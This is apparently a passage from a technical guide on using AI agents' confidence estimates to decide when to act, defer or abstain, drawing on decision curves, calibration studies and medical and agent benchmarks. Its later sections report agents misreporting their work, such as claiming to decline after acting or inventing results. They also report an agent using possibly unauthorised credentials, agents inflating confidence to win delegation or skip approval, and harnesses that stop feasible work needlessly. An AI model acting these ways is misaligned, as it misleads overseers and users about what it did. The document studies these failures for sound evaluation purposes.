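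The engineer could also ignore the estimates and let the agent attempt nothing, which has a net benefit of 0, or attempt everything. With an overall success rate of π, attempting everything has a net benefit of

π − (1 − π) × t/(1 − t)

This is positive only if the threshold is below the success rate. A gate is worth having only if it does better than both policies.

Suppose an agent would succeed on 350 of 1,000 tasks, and the threshold for attempting one is 50%. If it predicts a 70% chance of success on every task, it attempts them all, and its net benefit is 0.35 − 0.65 = −0.30. GPT-5.2-Codex came close to this on SWE-bench Pro. Recalibration lowers every estimate to 35%, so the agent attempts nothing and its net benefit is 0. Another agent with the same overall success rate identifies 200 tasks on which it succeeds 80% of the time and attempts only those. Its 160 successes and 40 failures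 give a net benefit of 0.16 − 0.04 = 0.12. A perfect forecaster would attempt only the 350 tasks on which it would succeed, for a net benefit of 0.35.

In this example, calibration alone prevents harm but can't create a gain, because an agent that gives every task the same estimate can only attempt all of them or none. A gain requires discrimination, but even good discrimination doesn't help if all the estimates fall on the same side of the threshold. Suppose the second agent stated 90% for its 200 good tasks and 60% for the other 800, of which only 24% would succeed. It would attempt everything and get −0.30, although its AUROC would still be 0.70, the same as if it had stated the true rates of 80% and 24%.

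A decision curve plots net benefit against the threshold. The table gives five points on the curve for each set of estimates.

| Threshold | 20% | 30% | 50% | 65% | 85% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successes cancelled by one failure | 0.25 | 0.43 | 1 | 1.86 | 5.67 |
| Attempt everything | 0.19 | 0.07 | −0.30 | −0.86 | −3.33 |
| Attempt nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| States 70% for every task | 0.19 | 0.07 | −0.30 | −0.86 | 0 |
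| States 35% for every task | 0.19 | 0.07 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| States 80% for 200 tasks, 24% for the rest | 0.19 | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0 |
| States 90% for 200 tasks, 60% for the rest | 0.19 | 0.07 | −0.30 | 0.09 | −0.07 |

At a threshold of 20%, all four sets of estimates lead the agent to attempt everything, so neither calibration nor ranking makes a difference. At 65%, the overconfident agent in the last row does as well as the calibrated one because its 60% estimates now fall below the threshold. At 85%, its overconfidence does harm again because it attempts tasks it rates at 90% but completes only 80% of the time.

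A company that already lets its agent attempt everything may prefer to know how many failures a gate would avoid. At a threshold of 50%, the agent that attempts only its 200 good tasks avoids 610 failures and gives up 190 successes. That is worth as much as avoiding 420 failures without losing any successes.

Hoessly (2026), in *Why decision curves cross treat-all and treat-none*, rewrites net benefit in a form that is easier to check against records:

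NB(t) = s/(1 − t) × (success rate on attempted tasks − t)

Here s is the share of tasks the agent attempts. For the 200 good tasks, this gives 0.2/0.5 × (0.8 − 0.5) = 0.12. A gate therefore beats attempting nothing exactly when the success rate on attempted tasks is above the threshold. Hoessly also shows that it beats attempting everything exactly when the success rate on declined tasks would have been below the threshold. The engineer can check the first condition from her records, but checking the second requires results for the declined tasks.

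Hoessly (2026), in *Why Decision Curves Go Above or Below Treat-All and Treat-None*, an earlier version of the same paper, separates the effect of miscalibration by splitting the bracket in two:

(average estimate − t) + (success rate − average estimate)

For the agent that states 70% for every task, s/(1 − t) is 2, so the first part contributes 2 × 0.20 = 0.40 and the second contributes 2 × (−0.35) = −0.70. The net benefit would be 0.40 if the agent's estimates were correct, but its overconfidence reduces it to −0.30.

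### How much miscalibration matters

The two British models of cardiovascular risk show that calibration can affect decisions more than ranking does. NICE Framingham and QRISK2 ranked patients about equally well, but NICE Framingham overestimated risk. Van Calster and colleagues report that, at the usual 20% threshold, NICE Framingham would select 206 of every 1,000 men for treatment, compared with 110 for QRISK2.

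We can estimate the harm from such overestimates using *Predicting cardiovascular risk in England and Wales*, which developed QRISK2 and tested it against a modified Framingham score. The Framingham score put 112,156 patients at or above the 20% threshold, but QRISK2 put 46,094 of them below it. The observed ten-year risk among these 46,094 patients was 16.6%. At a threshold of 20%, four unnecessary treatments cancel out one necessary one, so treating 100 of these patients would have a net benefit of 16.6 − 83.4/4, or about −4 true positives. The loss per patient is small because 16.6% is close to the threshold, and at a threshold of 15% it would have been right to treat them. QRISK2 also ranked patients somewhat better in this study, so calibration may not explain the whole difference.

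Estimates that are too low also cause harm. Vickers and colleagues cite a model for deciding which men with signs of prostate cancer should have a biopsy. The model underestimated the men's risk, so using it had a lower net benefit than giving all of them a biopsy. An underconfident agent would similarly turn down tasks it should attempt.

Miscalibrated estimates can still be useful if most of them fall on the right side of the threshold. *A framework for quantifying net benefits of alternative prognostic models* notes that net benefit is most sensitive to errors in estimates close to the threshold. In its data, poor calibration lowered the net benefit of individual models but had little effect on the differences between models with similar errors. An engineer comparing two equally overconfident agents may therefore still pick the better one.

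Estimates that do better than both simple policies may still need correction. In *Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores*, Mishra, McClelland and colleagues describe a clinical case in which a miscalibrated model beat treating everyone and treating no one, but recalibration could still have improved it substantially. Suppose an agent states 95% for 200 tasks with an 80% success rate, 70% for 100 tasks with a 40% success rate, and 30% for the other 700. At a threshold of 50%, it attempts 300 tasks and has a net benefit of 0.10. After recalibration, it would defer the middle group and have a net benefit of 0.12.

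Millard, Sperrin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models*, propose a way to show how much recalibration could help. At each threshold, they try every cutoff on the stated estimates and plot the highest net benefit. For the agent that states 90% and 60%, the best cutoff at a threshold of 50% lies between those estimates and gives a net benefit of 0.12 instead of −0.30. For the agent that always states 70%, the best possible net benefit is 0, so the engineer would need estimates that rank the tasks better to gain anything. These figures are somewhat optimistic because the method chooses the cutoff and measures the result on the same tasks.

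Good calibration provides some protection even when ranking is poor. If tasks with the same estimate succeed at that rate, a gate will on average do no worse than attempting every task or none. Hoessly notes that this holds overall but can fail for a subgroup. For example, the agent described earlier states 70% for equal numbers of Python and JavaScript tasks but succeeds on 85% of the Python tasks and 55% of the JavaScript tasks. At a threshold of 60%, attempting all of them has a net benefit of 0.25, but the JavaScript tasks alone have a net benefit of −0.13, so a team that works only in JavaScript would be better off without the agent.

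### Unknown and varying costs

The engineer may not know L and G. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) raises this objection to cost-based rules, and adds that Chow's rule also needs exact probabilities, which nobody has in practice. It instead proposes limiting how many cases a system may refuse. An engineer could similarly cap the share of failures among the tasks she accepts. But any such limit reflects a judgement about how many failures are tolerable, even if she never states it as a cost.

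Vickers and colleagues reply that nobody can use a probability to make a decision without a threshold. A model that reports a 40% risk of cancer is no help if no one can say whether that risk is high or low. Judging the model requires only a reasonable range of thresholds, which people can find by considering how many unnecessary interventions they would accept. A doctor who would do at most ten biopsies to find one serious cancer has a threshold of 10%. For prostate biopsies, Vickers and colleagues draw the curve only up to a threshold of 20%, because they think it unreasonable to require a higher risk before doing a biopsy.

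If one policy does best across the whole range of thresholds, the choice of policy doesn't depend on the exact threshold. In the table of invented agents, the agent that outputs 80% and 24% does at least as well as any alternative at thresholds between 30% and 65%. An engineer could choose it knowing only that the loss from a failure is between half and twice the gain from a success. She would still have to set a threshold to run the gate.

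She should choose the range of thresholds before she looks at the curve. Vickers and colleagues call it a fundamental mistake to recommend thresholds after seeing where a model performs well. Rousson and Zumbrunn show how choosing a cutoff from the data can go wrong. They predicted deaths from heart disease over 30 years in 4,658 people and chose the cutoff with the highest sum of sensitivity (the share of deaths it flagged) and specificity (the share of survivors it didn't flag). That cutoff was 0.306, close to the overall death rate of 30%. Using it was worse than treating no one for doctors whose own thresholds were much higher, and worse than treating everyone for doctors whose thresholds were much lower.

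Net benefit also assumes that every success has the same value and every failure the same cost, which is unrealistic for an agent that handles both cosmetic fixes and payment code. The engineer can set a separate threshold for each kind of task, much as the cost of refusing can vary from case to case in Chow's rule. She can then judge the whole gate by adding up the gains and losses in dollars, so that more valuable successes count for more.

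She can't get the same answer by averaging the decision curve. Millard and colleagues explain that a decision curve fixes the value of a true positive at 1 for every threshold and changes only the penalty for a false positive. They compare it with a Brier curve, a type of cost curve, which plots expected loss instead of benefit. At a threshold t, the Brier curve's penalties are 2(1 − t) for a missed success and 2t for a failed attempt, so they always add up to 2. Both curves rank agents the same way at any one threshold, but the rankings can differ when the curves are averaged over a range of thresholds.

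The Brier score is the area under the Brier curve, so it reflects performance at every threshold from 0 to 1, including many that the engineer would never use. Millard and colleagues conclude that neither set of costs suits most situations and that people should work out the costs from the decision they face. In prostate screening, for example, both costs change together as men age. Older men have fewer years of life to gain and a higher risk of complications, so they tend to have higher thresholds.

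Making the forecast also costs money. Vickers and colleagues subtract the harm or expense of a test from its net benefit. If a forecast costs 10 cents and a success is worth $5, the forecast costs 0.02 of a success, which reduces a net benefit of 0.12 to 0.10.

Researchers disagree on how much statistical uncertainty should matter. Vickers and colleagues argue that a decision-maker should choose the option with the highest expected benefit, even if its advantage isn't statistically significant. They add that confidence intervals can help show whether more research is needed. Hoessly recommends always showing the uncertainty. For the agent with a net benefit of 0.12, the 95% margin of error would be about 0.08 with 100 tasks and 0.03 with 1,000. An engineer who must choose now can pick the option with the higher estimated net benefit, but with only 100 results she would be wise to keep testing.

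### Letting the model decide

The engineer could tell the agent the costs and let it choose, instead of applying a threshold herself. Barkan and colleagues tested this in their paid-contract experiment. Each model faced 512 sequences of nine contracts, one for every possible order of solvable and unsolvable tasks. For each contract, it stated its chance of success and its decision in the same reply. If it accepted, it wrote the code and learned whether it had gained or lost a dollar. The researchers kept earlier contracts and their results in view and instructed the model to treat past failures as a sign of overconfidence.

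With these payoffs, the average profit per contract in dollars equals the net benefit at a threshold of 50%. An agent that accepted every contract or declined every contract would earn nothing on average, and a perfect forecaster would earn 50 cents per contract.

All the models were still overconfident at the ninth contract, but some had become much more selective. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting about half of them, the same share a perfect forecaster would accept, and its profit rose even though its AUROC did not. GPT-4.1 ranked tasks slightly better with experience but hardly changed how many it accepted, and its profit stayed close to zero. The other Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also earned much more by the end, mainly because they declined more often. More capable models generally learned better, although Claude Opus 4 did worse than every Sonnet model.

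Declining more often can raise a model's profit even if its ranking of tasks doesn't improve. A model that ranks tasks better than chance gains nothing from that ability if it accepts every task. If it instead declines the half of 100 contracts that it ranks as least likely to succeed, and keeps 35 solvable tasks and 15 unsolvable ones, its profit rises from zero to 20 cents per contract offered.

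Barkan and colleagues also checked whether the decisions were rational given the stated probabilities. They grouped the contracts by how much money the model had at the time and found the cutoff in each group that best separated accepted contracts from declined ones. Nearly all the decisions were consistent with these cutoffs. The models were also risk-averse, since their cutoffs required better than even odds to risk a dollar to win a dollar. This caution can make up for overconfidence. If a model succeeds only 50% of the time when it states 80%, then 80% is the right cutoff for these contracts.

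This is weaker evidence of rationality than it may seem, because the researchers chose the cutoffs to fit the decisions, and a low cutoff will fit any model that accepts almost everything. A model that gives a probability and a decision in the same reply may also simply make the two agree.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, varied the stakes and found much poorer decisions. Models could answer or decline exam questions, gaining one point for a right answer and losing between 0.1 and 100 points for a wrong one. The probability of being right needed to justify answering therefore ranged from 9% to 99%. The models almost never declined, even when the penalty was very high, and telling them to use their confidence to decide made little difference.

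The researchers then ignored the models' decisions and applied the threshold to the models' stated confidence instead. The table shows results for three of the ten models on Humanity's Last Exam, averaged over penalties of 10 or more. The scores are scaled to the size of the penalty, and declining every question would score 0.

| Model | Average confidence | Decisions consistent with the threshold | Score with its own decisions | Score with the threshold applied |
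|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | 40% | −0.52 | −0.17 |
| GPT-5 nano | 51% | 19% | −0.69 | −0.004 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 with reasoning | 76% | 12% | −0.61 | −0.03 |

Applying the threshold improved the scores of all ten models, but none scored higher than it would have by declining everything. Their stated confidence was far too high, with an ECE between 0.47 and 0.85, so too many wrong answers still passed the threshold. Wang and colleagues did not recalibrate the confidence first, though doing so would probably have prevented much of the remaining loss.

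The two studies don't necessarily conflict. A model may stick to a consistent cutoff when the stakes are always a dollar, as Barkan and colleagues found, but fail to raise it when the penalty for a mistake becomes 100 times as large. The models in Barkan's study also saw the results of earlier decisions, while those in Wang's did not. Neither experiment involved long agent tasks, and in the exam study the models judged answers they had already produced. Still, the engineer has good reason to ask the agent only for a probability, correct it using past results, and apply the threshold outside the model.

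## Using estimates to gate abstention and deferral

The engineer now has corrected estimates and a threshold based on her costs. If she lets tasks above the threshold run unchecked, she also needs to know how often they will fail and how sure she can be of that figure.

### The risk–coverage curve

A risk–coverage curve shows how the failure rate among accepted tasks changes as a gate accepts more of them. To draw it, the engineer ranks past tasks by their estimated chance of success and accepts them from the highest down. Coverage is the share of all tasks she has accepted, and risk is the failure rate among them. If the estimates rank tasks no better than chance, the curve is flat at the overall failure rate. If they rank tasks perfectly, risk stays at zero until coverage reaches the overall success rate, then rises. Recalibration doesn't change the curve as long as it keeps the tasks in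 the same order.

*Budgeted Act-or-Defer Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation with Local Reliability Bounds* (2026) gives points on such curves for a system in which several language models discuss an exam question and then either answer it or defer. The questions include some from MMLU-Pro, which covers many subjects, and LogiQA, which tests logical reasoning.

| Questions | Coverage | Wrong answers among those given | Wrong answers as a share of all questions |
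|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 33% | 2.1% | 0.7% |
| MMLU-Pro | 55% | 3.7% | 2.1% |
| MMLU-Pro | 66% | 4.9% | 3.2% |
| LogiQA | 54% | 13.1% | 7.0% |
| LogiQA | 75% | 17.0% | 12.8% |

At about the same coverage, the system was wrong more than three times as often on LogiQA as on MMLU-Pro. A gate that accepts the most confident half of an agent's work may therefore be safe for one kind of task and unsafe for another. The last two columns are easy to confuse. An engineer who wants to know how far to trust an accepted task needs the third column, because the fourth can look good just by the gate accepting very little.

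Even a perfect ranking can't make a weak agent safe at high coverage. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, gives the smallest share of tasks that a gate must decline if the overall failure rate is μ and the limit among accepted tasks is α:

(μ − α) / (1 − α)

If the agent fails on a fraction μ of all tasks and at most a fraction α of the accepted tasks may fail, it can accept at most (1 − μ)/(1 − α) of the tasks, even if it ranks them perfectly. GPT-5.2-Codex failed on 65% of the SWE-bench Pro tasks, so with a limit of 10% it would have to decline at least 61% of them. Its actual ranking was barely better than chance, so it would have to decline far more.

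### Setting a limit on failures

A low failure rate on past tasks may be luck. Suppose the tasks that a gate accepts really fail 1% of the time. The chance that n of them in a row succeed is 0.99ⁿ, which first drops below 5% at n = 299:

0.99²⁹⁹ ≈ 0.0495

If 299 accepted tasks all succeed, the engineer can therefore claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%. The table gives the number of accepted tasks she needs for other limits and for samples that include failures.

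| Claimed failure rate | No failures | One failure | Two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 10% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| Below 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| Below 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

A gate that accepts a fifth of all tasks would need about 1,500 forecasts to accept 299 tasks. A safe gate can also fail the test. If its true failure rate is 0.5%, it will produce 299 successes in a row only 22% of the time, so the engineer should plan for more tasks than the minimum.

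She also has to choose the threshold before she counts the failures. If she tries 100 thresholds and keeps the loosest one that passes, she has 100 chances to pass one by luck. She could divide the 5% chance of error among the thresholds, but each would then need 757 accepted tasks without a failure to support a limit of 1%. Kotte instead tests the strictest threshold first and moves to looser ones until one fails, without having to divide the 5%.

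Conformal risk control is another way to set a threshold. *CORA* (2026) uses it for agents that operate mobile apps. A separate model scores the risk of each proposed action, and the agent acts only if the score is low enough. The researchers take n past actions with known results and choose the loosest threshold for which

(harmful actions the gate would have let through + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

With 299 past actions and a limit of 1%, the gate may let through two harmful ones, since 3/300 is exactly 1%. With fewer than 99 past actions, no threshold can meet the limit.

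This is more lenient than the binomial test for two reasons. The guarantee holds on average over many repetitions of the whole procedure, whereas the binomial test gives 95% confidence in one particular threshold. The formula also divides by all proposed actions, including those the gate stops. If the gate lets through a tenth of them, an overall limit of 1% allows 10% of the executed actions to be harmful.

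An agent can use a related method to decide when to ask for help. *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (2026) describes KnowNo, a robot planner in which a language model scores several possible next actions. Its developers set the score threshold using example instructions whose correct actions they knew, so that the actions above it include the correct one with a chosen probability. If only one action scores above the threshold, the robot takes it. Otherwise, it asks a person. *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) instead sets a robot's threshold from the results of complete tasks, because one uncertain action can change everything that follows. The engineer should do the same, since she wants to limit failed tasks rather than bad steps.

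All these methods assume that future tasks resemble the test tasks. The conformal methods require exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the test and future tasks is equally likely. A new model version or a new kind of customer breaks this assumption. Kotte set thresholds on one dataset and applied them to another in 16 combinations, and the error rate exceeded the limit in 14. Like calibration, an error limit can hold overall but fail for a subgroup of tasks.

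### Do agents hold back when they should?

An agent that recognised when to stop might not need a gate. AgentAbstain tests this ability with 263 pairs of nearly identical tasks. The agent should complete one task in each pair and abstain from the other, which contains a reason not to act. An agent that always acts or always refuses gets no pairs right, and one that decides at random gets at most 25% of pairs right.

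Liu and colleagues tested 17 models. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, handled both tasks correctly in 59.5% of pairs, Claude Opus 4.7 did so in 59.4%, and 13 models scored below 50%. On average, the models acted correctly on 80.6% of the sound tasks but abstained on only 59.1% of the unsound ones. They were no better at abstaining when a task involved an action that would change something, such as sending an email or deleting a file (58.5% correct), than when it asked only for information (61.8%).

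When the reason to stop appeared during the work, 74% of the failures to abstain came after the agent had already seen that reason in a tool's output. In 115 runs, the agent took the action or delivered the result and then told the user that it had declined.

Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, tested the decision before execution more directly. They found the tools that several models had all used to complete a task, then removed those tools to make the task impossible. This produced 1,036 tasks, and people who checked 283 of them agreed that about 94% were impossible. Nine models had to judge whether each task was feasible before starting. GPT-5.5 wrongly went ahead on 23.5% of the tasks and Qwen3.5-9B on 73.9%. Splitting the work between a planner and an executor lowered the average rate from 54.6% to 17.5%.

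A model can achieve a low rate of wrongly continuing by stopping too often, so a low rate alone doesn't show good judgement. GPT-5.5 and GPT-OSS-120B continued least often on impossible tasks, but they also had the lowest success rates on the original, feasible tasks (51% and 50%, against 57% to 60% for the others). Cheng and colleagues interpret GPT-5.5's result as better discrimination between the two kinds of task, but general caution could explain part of it because their main measures don't include needless stops.

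In the "Agentic Self-Awareness" experiments, Chen and colleagues measured separately whether an agent recognised a problem and whether it acted on it. GPT-5.5 identified the obstacle in 54 of the 64 command-line tasks that it should have abandoned (84.4%), but it stopped for the right reason and without inventing a result in only 26 (40.6%). Chen and colleagues also cite OpenAI's account of the 2026 Hugging Face incident, in which an agent acknowledged that using some exposed credentials might be unauthorised, yet the activity continued.

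They also searched for a harness that would make the agent stop more reliably. A search that rewarded only correct abstention raised the score on the command-line tasks from 45.3% to 93.8%, but the researchers did not test the chosen harness on new impossible tasks. A separate search on customer-service tasks raised the score from 42.2% to 60.9% on the tasks used for the search, but the score stayed at 25% on 32 new impossible tasks. This second harness is the one that completed only 9 of 32 feasible tasks instead of 19, so it cut completed work by more than half without improving abstention on new tasks. A search that also rewarded completing feasible tasks produced a harness that still completed 19. It stopped correctly on 10 of the 32 impossible tasks instead of 8, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

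Needless abstention matters more when fewer tasks contain a reason to stop. In AgentAbstain, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 had almost the same paired score, but Gemini correctly handled 90.5% of the sound tasks and 65.4% of those with a reason to stop, while Opus handled 76.5% and 79.0%. If one task in ten contains a reason to stop, Opus would prevent about 1.4 more mistakes per 100 tasks than Gemini but leave 12.6 more sound tasks undone. Opus would be the better choice only if one wrong action did more harm than about nine missed tasks.

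Models also use different confidence thresholds when deciding whether to act. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) gave eight models the accuracy of their predictions in each situation and recorded how often they passed the decision to a person. At the same accuracy, these rates differed widely, even among models from one developer. An engineer who replaces a model could therefore change the threshold without knowing it, unless she applies the threshold outside the model.

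### Selective automation in medicine

Several medical studies have used confidence to decide which cases a doctor must see. In *Teaching LLMs to Recommend and Defer in Underrepresented Epilepsy Care* (Rajesh, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), a system proposed drugs for children with epilepsy in Uganda, where specialists are scarce. Its proposals matched the treating doctor's prescription in 70% to 75% of all cases, 95% of the half with the highest confidence, and 99% of the quarter with the highest confidence.

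*Evidence sufficiency assessment enables cost-effective review allocation in on-premise clinical AI agents* (Qiu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) adds a statistical test that such a gate must pass before a hospital may rely on it. A small model, Qwen3.5-4B, questions a simulated patient, orders tests and makes a diagnosis. It then rates whether the evidence it collected is enough for a diagnosis, without seeing its own reasoning or conclusion. The gate accepts the half of cases with the highest ratings, but only if a 95% lower confidence limit on the accuracy of their diagnoses is at least 95%. If the gate fails this test, the system diagnoses each case five times and uses the agreement between runs as its confidence. If the gate still fails with this measure, doctors review every case.

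The researchers tested this on 1,605 cases, repeating the split between calibration and test cases 200 times.

| Cases | Accuracy in the accepted half, one run | What the procedure did |
|---|---|---|
| Seven common acute conditions | 98.9% | Accepted one run in 98% of splits |
| Four abdominal conditions | 96.7% | Moved to five runs in 82.5% of splits |
| Many specialties | 55.5% | Deferred every case, even with the required accuracy lowered to 90% |
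| Liver cancer, full records | 98.9% | Deferred every case in 72% of splits |
| Liver cancer, no imaging | 84.6% | Deferred every case in nearly all splits |

The fourth row shows the effect of a small sample. The hospital had only 120 calibration cases and the gate accepted 60 of them, so a single error is enough to fail the test. The last row shows why five runs can't always replace a doctor. Without the scans, the model often made the same wrong diagnosis in all five runs, so their agreement was no evidence that it was right.

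Confidence from a single run can work about as well as agreement among five runs. *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent called Decision2Care on 546 emergency admissions covering 12 diseases. The agent kept the 269 cases in which its confidence was at least 70%, and it diagnosed 265 of them (98.5%) correctly. The other 277 cases went to review and included 67 of its 71 errors. By a binomial calculation, four errors in 269 cases support a claim that the error rate among kept cases is at most about 3.4%, but not a claim that it is at most 1%.

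In each of the four confident errors, a single imaging report raised the agent's confidence from below 50% to above 70%. The researchers then replaced the decisive test results with normal findings in every case. The agent became much more cautious and kept only 4.2% of cases, but its accuracy on those fell to 84.3%. The gate therefore prevented most of the damage from misleading evidence, but the error rate measured on the unaltered cases no longer applied.

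Results are weaker when researchers demand a formal limit on errors in harder material. In *Adapt or Calibrate?*, Khanmohammadi, Thind and Ghassemi (2026) asked how many answers to questions about medical images a hospital could accept without review. They tested five models and nine confidence measures on three benchmarks. With a 20% error limit and about 1,000 labelled questions from the SLAKE benchmark, the best existing measure let through 11.5% of answers when all five models shared one threshold. When each model had its own threshold, a suitable measure let through about half the answers from each of the three most accurate models. No shared threshold met a 10% limit, and no threshold of either kind met a 5% limit.

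Coverage, the share of answers allowed through, depended heavily on how the researchers used the labels. With 1,000 labels, coverage for one measure was 6.8% when they used all the labels to set the threshold, and 37.6% when they used half to retrain the measure and half to set the threshold. But with 500 labels and one model, retraining reduced coverage from 48.7% to 5.1% because too few labels remained to set the threshold.

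A hospital with no labels might accept answers with a confidence of at least 80%. When Khanmohammadi and colleagues tried this, the error rate exceeded 20% in 12 of the 28 cases in which the rule accepted any answers. In the same study, all five models answered the same questions, so their answers were not independent. Treating them as independent seemed to justify accepting 26.9% of answers for one measure instead of 6.0%, but with the looser threshold, the error rate on new questions exceeded the 20% limit.

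### Confidence at the moment of action

A gate accepts the tasks with the highest estimates, and those estimates are the most likely to be too high. Suppose an agent faces 100 easy tasks with a 95% success rate and 900 hard ones with a 10% success rate. It estimates 95% for every easy task and for 45 hard ones that it mistakes for easy. Those 45 are only 5% of the hard tasks, so its estimates look good in most respects. But a gate that requires an estimate of at least 90% accepts 145 tasks, of which about 100 succeed, so the success rate is 69% rather than the estimated 95%. If only 50 of the 1,000 tasks are easy and the agent mistakes the same share of hard tasks for easy, the success rate among accepted tasks falls to about 54%.

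*Confident at the moment of action* (Joshi, 2026) reports a more extreme case, from a variant of chess where a player can secretly transfer royal status from the king to another piece. Capturing the royal piece wins the game. On every turn, a model chose a move and stated how likely each enemy piece was to be royal. In 80 games, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite captured 62 pieces that it had rated at least 50% likely to be royal, and only one was.

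The result held in two separate batches of games, with 0 correct captures out of 22 in one and 1 out of 40 in the other. Other models did better, but the samples are small.

| Model | Correct captures at 50% confidence or more |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 1 of 62 |
| GPT-5 mini | 2 of 14 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 7 of 24 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, with a larger output limit | 4 of 10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4 of 8 |

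The failure arises partly because a player can capture only a piece that the opponent has left exposed, and exposed pieces are less likely to be royal. Looking only at captures therefore selects cases in which the model's belief is probably wrong. An agent could have a similar problem if the tasks that look simplest often have descriptions that leave out the difficulty.

The figure of 1 in 62 does not estimate how often gates fail. The model gave its confidence in a piece's identity, not in the success of a task, and that model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, had already ranked as the worst calibrated of 15 on another benchmark. The problem was also close to impossible. Joshi found no method that reliably beat giving every piece the same probability once the rules no longer determined the answer. A well-calibrated model would also have been wrong about most pieces, but it would have assigned low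 probabilities, so a gate would have stopped it.

Joshi also describes a game that the model won by capturing a piece it had given no chance of being royal. A company that recorded only wins and losses would have counted that as a success. The engineer should therefore measure how often the tasks her gate accepts fail, in the setting where she uses the gate, and compare that rate with the estimates for the same tasks.

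### Adding review and removing it

The same gate can be safe or dangerous, depending on how much of the agent's work people reviewed before the gate was added. If nobody reviewed the work, sending low-confidence tasks to a person adds a safeguard. This does some good even when the confidence estimates rank tasks poorly, as long as reviewers don't make things worse and nobody trusts the remaining tasks more than before. If a person reviewed everything, letting high-confidence tasks skip review removes a safeguard, and any failure in those tasks that the reviewer would have caught does new harm.

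Decision2Care's results illustrate the difference. In a hospital where nobody checked the agent's diagnoses, the gate would send 67 of the 71 errors to a doctor. In a hospital where doctors checked every diagnosis, it would save them 546 − 277 = 269 reviews but let four errors through. The first hospital needs evidence that the gate finds errors better than random checks would, while the second needs an upper limit on errors among the cases that skip review, measured on its own patients.

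A limit on the failure rate is not enough when some failures are far worse than others. The engineer might tolerate a disaster, such as the loss of a customer's data, in at most one task in 10,000. To show with 95% confidence that the agent meets that limit, she would need 29,956 accepted tasks without a disaster. Few companies could run such a test, and the agent would probably have changed before it ended. For irreversible actions, she should therefore use the agent's confidence only to add review, never to remove it. She can also make more actions reversible, for example by having the agent book the new flight before it cancels the old one.

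Deferral helps only if the reviewer does better than the agent on the deferred tasks. Decision2Care was right in 210 of the 277 cases it sent to review, or 76%. Bao and colleagues cite an earlier test on a random sample of cases from one of their benchmarks, in which four physicians diagnosed 78% correctly. The deferred cases are probably harder than that sample, so a doctor who started over without the agent's findings might do no better than the agent.

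Imperfect review also limits what a stricter gate can achieve. If doctors caught 80% of the 67 errors sent to them, about 13 would remain, compared with four among the cases that skipped review. Better review would therefore help more than a higher threshold.

Reviewers also have limited time. Qiu and colleagues warn that doctors who must check every case under a heavy workload start to dismiss alerts by reflex. Suppose reviewers have time for 200 cases but the gate defers 277. If the hospital lowered the threshold to make up the difference, the gate would accept 77 cases that the original test did not cover. The hospital would have to test the lower threshold too, or leave those cases waiting.

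### An agent rewarded for passing the gate

Training can give an agent a reason to overstate its chances of success, and the arguments for a gate so far assume that it has none. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (Lovén, Do and colleagues, 2026) studies an agent with two rewards, one for accurate confidence and one for tasks it may carry out without approval. It proves that if some tasks fall below the approval threshold, such an agent cannot always do all three of the following: choose the most useful action, state its true confidence and avoid asking for approval.

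An agent rewarded for both accuracy and approval can earn more by exaggerating its chance of success. Suppose the true chance is p, the approval threshold is t, and the accuracy reward is the Brier score with weight w. Stating t instead of p lowers the agent's expected accuracy reward by w(t − p)², so exaggerating is the better choice whenever the reward for approval is larger than that. With a threshold of 80% and a true chance of 60%, the loss is 0.04w, so an approval reward of 0.05w is enough. Such an agent would still be honest about hopeless tasks and those safely above the threshold, but its false estimates would cluster at the threshold, where they do the most damage.

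Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026), in *The Confidence Game*, put a language model in the role of an agent that earns a fee whenever a user gives it a task, whether or not it succeeds. They told the model its true chance of success, so it didn't have to estimate it, but it still claimed high confidence on 56% of the tasks it would probably fail. In their theory, the agent can safely lie once because a user who believes it is honest will attribute the failure to bad luck.

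Recalibration can't fully repair this. Arghal and colleagues calculate that the model's reports lost users 68% of what they could have gained from delegating. About 71% of that loss came from missing information, because the model gave the same report for good and bad tasks, and no correction can separate them. The better remedy is to remove the incentive. The engineer can get the forecast from a separate system that is rewarded only for accuracy and so gains nothing from approval. She should also avoid rewarding the agent for how many tasks it completes without help, since this rewards it for passing the gate.

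### Confidence or outside checks

The case for gating is strongest when no other check is available before the work starts. A forecast takes little compute, can prevent a harmful first step, and can cover problems that no test detects. A robot given an ambiguous instruction cannot verify which object the user means, but it can detect that two actions seem equally likely. The medical studies also show that gating can cut expert reviews by about half when the cases are familiar and the evidence is complete.

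Outside checks are useful because they don't depend on the agent's estimate of its own success. A payment system that rejects any refund above $100 works just as well when the agent is wrongly certain. *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* separates independently verified checks from fallible ones, such as a simulator or a second language model. A fallible check needs testing against real results before anyone can rely on it. Many tasks have no verified check, or only one that is too expensive to run, and some checks catch errors too late to undo the damage.

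Using both the gate and the tests is usually better than using only one, but their combined protection is easy to overstate. Suppose 5% of the patches that pass the engineer's gate are faulty, and her automatic tests catch 90% of faulty patches overall. If the agent's errors and the tests' errors are unrelated, about 0.5% of the patches that reach customers will be faulty. If the tests tend to miss the same faulty patches that the agent is overconfident about, the figure could be close to 5%. She can estimate it by having people inspect a random sample of the patches that passed both. Until then, she should let patches skip human review only on tasks that her team can easily undo.

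## Monitoring for drift when the gate hides outcomes

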